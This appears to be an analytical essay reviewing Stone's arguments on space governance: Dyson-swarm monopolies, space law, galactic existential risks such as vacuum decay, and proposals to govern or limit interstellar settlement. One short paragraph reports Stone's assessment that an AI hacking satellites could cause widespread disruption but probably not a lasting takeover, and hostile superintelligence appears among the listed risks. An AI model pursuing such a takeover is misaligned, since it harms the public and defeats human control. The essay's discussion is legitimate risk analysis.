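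Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that the contest would get as far as the Sun. In August 2025 he had argued in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that economic growth could speed up continuously after AGI, because countries could turn output into more AI labour, which would produce more output. Two countries growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size, but under this accelerating growth the larger economy also grows at the higher rate, so its share keeps rising. A country or trading bloc with more than half of world output might eventually produce over 99% of it if it could stop its technology from spreading, though Davidson wasn't sure that it could.

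Commenting on Stone's post, Davidson couldn't tell whether anything specific to space favoured the first mover, or whether the argument just rested on this kind of growth again. He guessed that the Earth has enough room for growth for one actor to gain a decisive advantage without leaving it. In that case, the contest over the Sun might not add much. Stone agreed that the threat was quite similar and allowed that the contest in space might not matter very much. But he suggested that a first mover might shut others out of space, or reach resources first and defend them, though he wasn't sure about the defence. Industry in space might also become worthwhile later, when growth on Earth slows down. It wasn't clear to him that the Earth dominates, and he was still trying to work out how often the decisive advantage would come in space.

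Davidson's own essay makes a better case for the importance of space than Stone's reply does. A country that outgrows the others on Earth eventually reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, so the others catch up. But if it takes the Solar System's resources while it is ahead, its lead becomes permanent. A country would then need to get ahead on Earth first and use space to stay ahead, so a 70/30 split between Earth and space doesn't mean much. This also makes the problem harder to govern, because the rules would have to restrain a country that might already produce 90% of the world's output.

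In a 2026 post, Stone concluded that an AI that hacked today's satellites could cause widespread disruption but probably couldn't achieve a lasting takeover with them alone. He warned readers not to take the post as an assessment of space governance as a cause area.

### Whether a Dyson swarm is legal

Stone writes that it is currently "completely legal to power grab with a Dyson swarm". Every step, from mining to collecting sunlight, has a precedent. He points out that NASA's Parker Solar Probe already orbits the Sun and collects its energy without legal trouble, that investors have put tens of millions of dollars into asteroid mining companies, and that Japan and the United States kept the asteroid samples their probes brought home.

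These precedents are very small, and two of them are scientific. They show that governments tolerate a probe with solar panels and a small capsule of dust, but they are little evidence of whether governments would tolerate a monopoly on sunlight. Stone acknowledges the dispute over space mining in a footnote.

Building a swarm is probably legal. The treaty leaves states free to use space and does not limit how many collectors they may fly. But if a swarm's owner used it to take control, leaving no usable sunlight or orbits for anyone else, other states could argue that the owner had appropriated part of outer space by use or occupation, which Article II forbids, and had denied them the equal footing promised in Article I. Shading a rival's collectors would clearly be grounds for consultation under Article IX. A private company would also need its government's authorisation under Article VI.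 SpaceX, for example, had to ask the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites.

Stone's claim is most clearly too strong when applied to a takeover by force. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty doesn't ban conventional weapons from open space, but Article III requires states to follow international law there, including the UN Charter, which forbids them to attack one another except in self-defence. Stone is right that no rule mentions Dyson swarms. The treaty's more serious weakness is enforcement, because an actor with thousands of times the energy of everyone else could ignore a request for consultation or leave the treaty.

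### What Stone would do about it

Stone illustrates the danger with a short story. In it, transformative AI arrives in 2030, the American approach to space resources prevails, and one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining. One of them starts making solar panels from what it mines to power more mining. It has a lead of about five years, and nobody can catch up. Stone asks readers when the takeover became inevitable. The question is fair because each step looks like ordinary business.

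One of Stone's three recommendations is to spread longtermist ideas in the space sector, so that more decision-makers take the moral importance of large-scale expansion seriously. This would be cheap, but it is the least connected to the threat, because an engineer can care about future generations and still work for the company that takes control of the Solar System.

Stone also proposes pushing for inclusive and cautious policy on asteroid mining, space-based solar power and manufacturing in space, especially with self-replicating machines. He expects any later rules on Dyson swarms to inherit the norms of these industries. This is the most promising of his proposals, but countries have to be cautious together. If a lead of a year or two can be decisive, a country that slows down alone lets someone else take the lead.

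Stone's figures suggest that early disclosure would be especially valuable. If growth were steady, a rival who noticed after two years would need about nine times the first mover's investment, or $4.5 billion. A rival who noticed after four years would need about 80 times, or $40 billion. States could agree to report large manufacturing projects in space without first settling who owns an asteroid, a question they have failed to resolve since 1979. Stone and Hamilton's planned work on space surveillance data could help to check such reports.

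The last recommendation is to take jobs in the space industry, as some people worried about AI have done at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees at the leading companies might influence the norms that form around Dyson swarms, but they would also help those companies build rockets, mines and factories faster. Launch capacity is already so concentrated in SpaceX, which now also owns an AI lab, that a talented recruit could easily do more to extend one company's lead than to strengthen the rules meant to limit it.

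## Why Stone wants governance settled before interstellar travel

On 18 June 2025, Stone argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that the chance of this outcome is just over 50%. His view is nearly the opposite of a common argument for settling space, which is that it would make humanity safer because no single asteroid or war could then kill everyone. The LessWrong version, which he posted a week later, opens more bluntly, with the claim that people are "very wrong" to think space colonisation increases long-term security.

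His argument has three premises:

1. Some disasters could destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation of any size. Stone calls these galactic x-risks.
2. Every independently run star system is another actor that could cause one, by accident or on purpose.
3. The distances between stars make it very hard for anyone to supervise all these actors.

Stone concludes that somebody will eventually cause such a disaster unless a very effective system of governance spreads with the settlers. That system may have to exist before the first ship leaves, because the first settlement could found others that nobody can call back.

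Most familiar catastrophes aren't galactic x-risks. Nuclear war and asteroid impacts threaten one planet, and a supernova reaches only the star systems around it, so people elsewhere would survive. Stone thinks that the most likely motive for causing a galactic x-risk is to end astronomical suffering, but that motives hardly matter when there are so many actors and so much time.

### Disasters that could destroy a galaxy

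Stone lists ten kinds of galactic x-risk, and vacuum decay is the hardest to defend against. In physics, the vacuum is the state that the fundamental fields settle into when nothing else is there. Ours may be metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If something pushed a small region into a lower-energy state, that region would expand at nearly the speed of light, changing the effective laws of physics and destroying everything it reached. No signal could outrun it by much, so nobody would get a useful warning.

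In June 2025, Stone put the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50%, and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation at 100%. For the 50%, he drew on a survey of 20 physics experts that he ran with three co-authors, published that October as Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. According to *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post on the results, the experts gave a mean probability of 46% that the vacuum is metastable. They disagreed widely, with answers split evenly into three groups: 0–10%, 50% and 70–95%.

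Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Stone's post, objected that a metastable vacuum isn't enough, because somebody also has to be able to trigger the decay, and the experts thought this significantly less likely. Stone replied that one respondent had convinced him that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden's counterexample was a black hole of 10^100 kilograms. Physicists can describe one, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter to build it from. Finnveden's objection seems right, and it makes Stone's 50% too high as an estimate of the danger from technology. The essay *Destroying the universe* gives a probability of about 90% that our vacuum is false, but concludes that triggering its decay is probably impossible, even for a galactic-scale civilisation.

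A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds, which requires no new physics. Stone borrowed a scenario from the science fiction writer Charlie Stross in which somebody releases one probe programmed to multiply, build lasers and fire on any planet with signs of technology. Stone was certain that such machines are possible and 75% confident that they would end a galactic civilisation. Finnveden doubted that they would, because Stross's probes kill civilisations before they become advanced, whereas an advanced one could watch for hostile machines and destroy them early. Stone largely accepted this in 2026, when he called the probes potentially easy to defend against unless they had time to grow in uninhabited space.

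Stone changed his mind during 2025 about who would win a war between stars. In June he thought that attackers would eventually beat any defence, though he knew that most people he had talked to disagreed. Finnveden, one of them, argued that an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny, distant target, so the defender can spoil the aim by moving unpredictably. By 30 November, in his post on the three stages of competition, Stone thought that defenders would win wars between stars with Dyson swarms. He estimated that the defender would need only a fifth of the energy the attacker used, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago, has to guess what defences will be there when its weapons arrive, and then waits another century to find out whether the attack worked. The defender can rebuild in the meantime. Stone still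 expected new settlements to be vulnerable and older ones to need permanent defences.

This change matters a lot for the original argument. Treating the ten pairs of probabilities in the June post as independent gives a 99.6% chance that at least one of the disasters is both possible and capable of ending a galactic civilisation. But three of the largest entries (self-replicating machines, hostile superintelligence and hostile aliens) depend mainly on attackers beating defenders. Without them, the figure falls to 74%. Much of the remainder comes from vacuum decay and speculative physics, such as time travel or collisions with other universes. Stone gave most of the speculative entries 10% to express his uncertainty, and said a conservative figure would be more like 1%.

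Stone also expects dangers that nobody has thought of. To estimate roughly how many, he listed 100 cosmic threats and counted the number that scientists had discovered in each decade. The rate seemed to have passed its peak, which suggests that the list is nearing completion, but he still assumed that he had named fewer than half of all galactic x-risks. The count is weak evidence about galactic x-risks either way, because most of the listed threats could destroy only the Earth.

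### Why one would eventually happen

Let *p* be the chance that a given star system ever causes a galactic x-risk, and let *n* be the number of independent systems. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In the November post, Stone supposes that people settle a billion star systems and that one in a million would cause a disaster. On average, a thousand would do so, and the chance that none does is about e^(−1000), or one in 10^434. Even with only a million systems, the chance of disaster would be 63%.

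The arithmetic is correct, but *p* has to be above zero. If physics rules these disasters out, no number of settlements will produce one. If *q* is the chance that they are possible, the overall risk is *q* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*], which approaches *q* rather than 100% as *n* grows. This explains how Stone can call disaster both inevitable and only slightly more likely than not. He thinks it is inevitable if the disasters are possible, but he isn't sure that they are.

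The commenter MichaelStJules made a similar point with coins. Suppose you keep flipping a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and you lose on the first tail. Each head is evidence that the coin has no tail. In the same way, a civilisation that survives for a long time should become more confident that it isn't vulnerable. Stone agreed, but asked how a civilisation could tell a coin that always lands heads from one that does so 99.9999999% of the time. With billions of star systems, that difference could decide whether the civilisation survives.

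Stone's confidence has varied. In November 2025 he was about 60% sure that galactic x-risks are real and become inevitable under some kinds of uncoordinated expansion. In February 2026 he put the chance that they are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day". The two estimates are for slightly different claims, but the second is clearly less settled.

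The formula also treats star systems as independent. If identical AIs ran every system the same way, a billion systems would behave more like a single system, and the chance of disaster would be close to either zero or one. Toby Ord, who had commented on a draft, added that the number of governments probably matters more than the number of people. A well-governed star system could double its population without doubling the risk, but doubling the number of independently governed systems might double the risk.

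Risk also accumulates over time. A constant risk of 1% per century makes disaster certain in the end, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, civilisation has about a 98% chance of surviving forever. Ord thinks humanity would need to cut the risk by some constant fraction each century, and settlement makes this much harder. To keep the risk to the whole galaxy at 1% per century with 100 billion settled systems, each system's risk would have to be about one in ten trillion per century. Ord thinks 1% might not be hard to reach within a few centuries, but is less sure that the lower figure is possible.

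### Six requirements and a ban

Stone's original solution was a system of governance that meets six requirements:

1. It spreads ahead of human civilisation, or at least with it.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galactic x-risk or to astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing either.
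6. It can identify emerging alien civilisations, and absorb them or work with them.

Stone includes astronomical suffering partly because it could be worse than extinction if it became permanent. He suggests that the governance system might need a back door that allows a galactic existential risk if the system fails to prevent such suffering.

Existing space law comes nowhere near meeting these requirements. Stone noted that the third, fourth and fifth "basically describe God", and thought that people might have to build a superintelligence to meet them. He admitted that the proposal has "very authoritarian vibes", and hoped that people would find a freer alternative through a long reflection.

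The second requirement, that nobody can overthrow the system, is the most worrying, because nobody could then remove it if it turned out to be corrupt, incompetent or wrong about morality. Aviel Parrack raised this in a comment that August. He had opposed strong space governance for fear of tyranny, but came to think it might be necessary even if defence beats attack, because nobody could then intervene in a star system that tortured its inhabitants. He suggested enforcers with great power but very narrow permissions, and definitions of "catastrophe" and "tyranny" that people could amend as their cultures changed. This is a better design than an unchangeable ruler, although whoever controlled the amendments would have a lot of power.

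Jacob Watts proposed a lighter, distributed monitoring system that would look only for dangerous projects, delete all other data and alert others instead of acting. Stone liked the idea but wondered whether somebody could trigger vacuum decay before help arrived. An alert would take years to reach even the nearest star, so the system would have to detect preparations long in advance or, as Baumann suggested, have some means of enforcement in each colony.

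Stone wrote that interstellar travel should be banned until people solve these problems. He put this in a list of "hot takes" for readers to disagree with, and in the comments on the LessWrong version he called avoiding interstellar travel "more of a personal preference than a strong opinion". He also doubted that the first launch would be irreversible. Early ships would be slow, so a later mission with better technology could overtake them and invite the settlers to join the common system, though the settlers might refuse. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission with people aboard, and a 25% chance of one by 2116.

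A ban would be hard to enforce because a single launch could be enough to defeat it, and the danger of a single launch is also why Stone wants a ban. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty leaves states free to explore space, so they would have to negotiate a new rule that binds everyone. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy would be best placed to enforce that rule, but Stone's other work is about preventing anyone from gaining that control. A coalition could share control, but its members would have to stay united for as long as the ban lasted.

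Several critics thought a ban would be unnecessary because AI would solve the problem first. Buck, a commenter on the EA Forum, expected people to send AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. Finnveden agreed, provided that people solve alignment, because settling other stars is so slow and difficult that very capable AIs would have plenty of time to find a solution. A LessWrong reader argued that a superintelligence would govern the physical world before any interstellar civilisation existed. Stone answered that less advanced AI might speed up spaceflight enough for a mission to leave before superintelligence arrives. If AI progress is fast, this gap may be short, and settlers who left during it would be slow enough that, by Stone's own account, later ships could catch them. But AI monitors would still have to meet most of his six requirements, so these replies are stronger objections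 to the ban than to his claim that settlers need governance.

On 26 June 2025, the forum's Toby Tremlett added a poll on whether "Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future". Four of the people who explained their votes in the comments disagreed, at strengths of 50%, 50%, 60% and 70%. In November 2025, Stone wrote that the effective altruist "community consensus" was about a 25% chance that galactic x-risks are a real problem. If he based this on the poll, the evidence was poor, because the voters were self-selected readers of one post and the question was different.

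### Less power, less divergence or fewer actors

Stone returned to the problem in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (19 February 2026) because he felt that the first post had left the solutions too open. The name comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had called Stone's idea the vulnerable universe hypothesis. Stone argues that a disaster becomes inevitable only if the actors in space are powerful, abundant and divergent, meaning that they act independently and can come to hold different values. Changing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger.

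People could make actors less powerful by limiting each civilisation's energy and matter to less than the amount needed to cause a disaster. This wouldn't help against dangers that need little energy, such as self-replicating spacecraft or a "memetic hazard", Stone's term for an idea harmful and contagious enough to bring down civilisations. Somebody would also have to enforce the limit. A single enforcer with more resources than everyone else might become corrupt or cause a disaster itself. If civilisations policed one another instead, a few could pool their resources and break the limit.

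Stone thinks divergence is probably the easiest of the three to change. Every new star system could start with the same AI and receive updates from a central authority on newly discovered dangers and advances in ethics. But one bad update or computer virus could then cripple them all. Civilisations might also converge without central control if there are moral truths that all advanced societies discover. Stone considers this one of the best reasons to be less alarmed, and says these civilisations would only need to agree not to risk destroying everything.

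But even this narrow agreement would have to be almost universal. If one in a million star systems disagreed, there would be a thousand dissenters among a billion systems. Convergence would not guarantee safety either. If Stone is right that the most likely motive for causing a disaster is to end suffering, advanced societies might converge on the view that ending suffering justifies one.

The simplest way to have fewer actors is to stay in the Solar System, but Stone rejects this as a permanent policy because it gives up nearly all the resources of the universe. People could instead send out machines to collect energy or create happy digital minds, without founding independent civilisations beyond the Solar System. Or, as Ord had suggested, people could live in virtual worlds from which they can't affect anything outside. These plans keep much of the potential value, but only if digital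 minds can be conscious. They also assume that there are no aliens. If there are, limiting human expansion doesn't limit the number of powerful actors, and Stone concedes that this could favour rapid expansion, the reverse of his earlier advice.

Stone doesn't choose a plan or repeat the call for a ban. He writes that any plan made now would probably be very bad, and that a superintelligence would replace it if people solve alignment. He thinks the most tractable work on the problem is AI alignment and general efforts to bring the world closer to viatopia, which brings him much closer to his critics. He still finds planning useful, partly because it shows which early decisions could close off good options later. He says that galactic x-risks motivated him to study extreme concentrations of power in space.

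### Whether settlement makes people safer

Stone cites Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020) for the view that space expansion increases existential risk, and a 2018 paper by Phil Torres for the view that colonising the galaxy would leave people less secure. As Stone recalls it, Deudney sees a self-sustaining colony on Mars as the point of no return, because its culture would diverge from Earth's and Earth could not control its actions.

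Stone's argument holds even without war, because accidents alone are enough to create the risk. Ord therefore found it more robust and easier to analyse than arguments about space wars. He had long wanted all settlements to share a constitution that forbids attacks on one another, but hadn't noticed that even peaceful, well-run settlements multiply some of the risk.

Ord's own position is that settlement first lowers the risk and then raises it. He illustrates this with a model in which each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle the lost planets, so people die out only if every planet fails in the same century or one of them causes a galactic disaster. For small numbers of planets, the risk per century is roughly

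0.1^*n* + *n*/1,000,000

The risk per century falls from about 10% with one planet to about 1% with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk reaches about 63%. Ord made up the inputs, so the number six is only illustrative. The turning point depends on the galactic risk, and if that is zero, adding planets always lowers the total risk.

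The philosopher David Thorstad challenges longtermists by arguing that the more likely humanity is to destroy itself, the less likely there is to be a long future worth protecting. If every century is worth *v* and carries the same risk of extinction, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds only *f* × *v* in expected value. Eliminating the risk for a hundred years would therefore be worth one extra century. To answer this challenge, longtermists need some reason to expect that the risk will fall sharply and stay low.

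In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Matthew Rendall considers whether settling space could provide that reason. He accepts that humanity's long-run prospects look poor without "a real game-changer", but he wrote the post as a critique of Thorstad. Stone's argument, published a year later, makes settlement a less reliable answer, and one commenter called it very bad news for longtermism. Under Ord's model, Rendall could still be partly right, because a few settlements could make people much safer even if billions would not. But much of the value longtermists hope for in space lies in those billions of settlements, where the danger Stone describes would be greatest.
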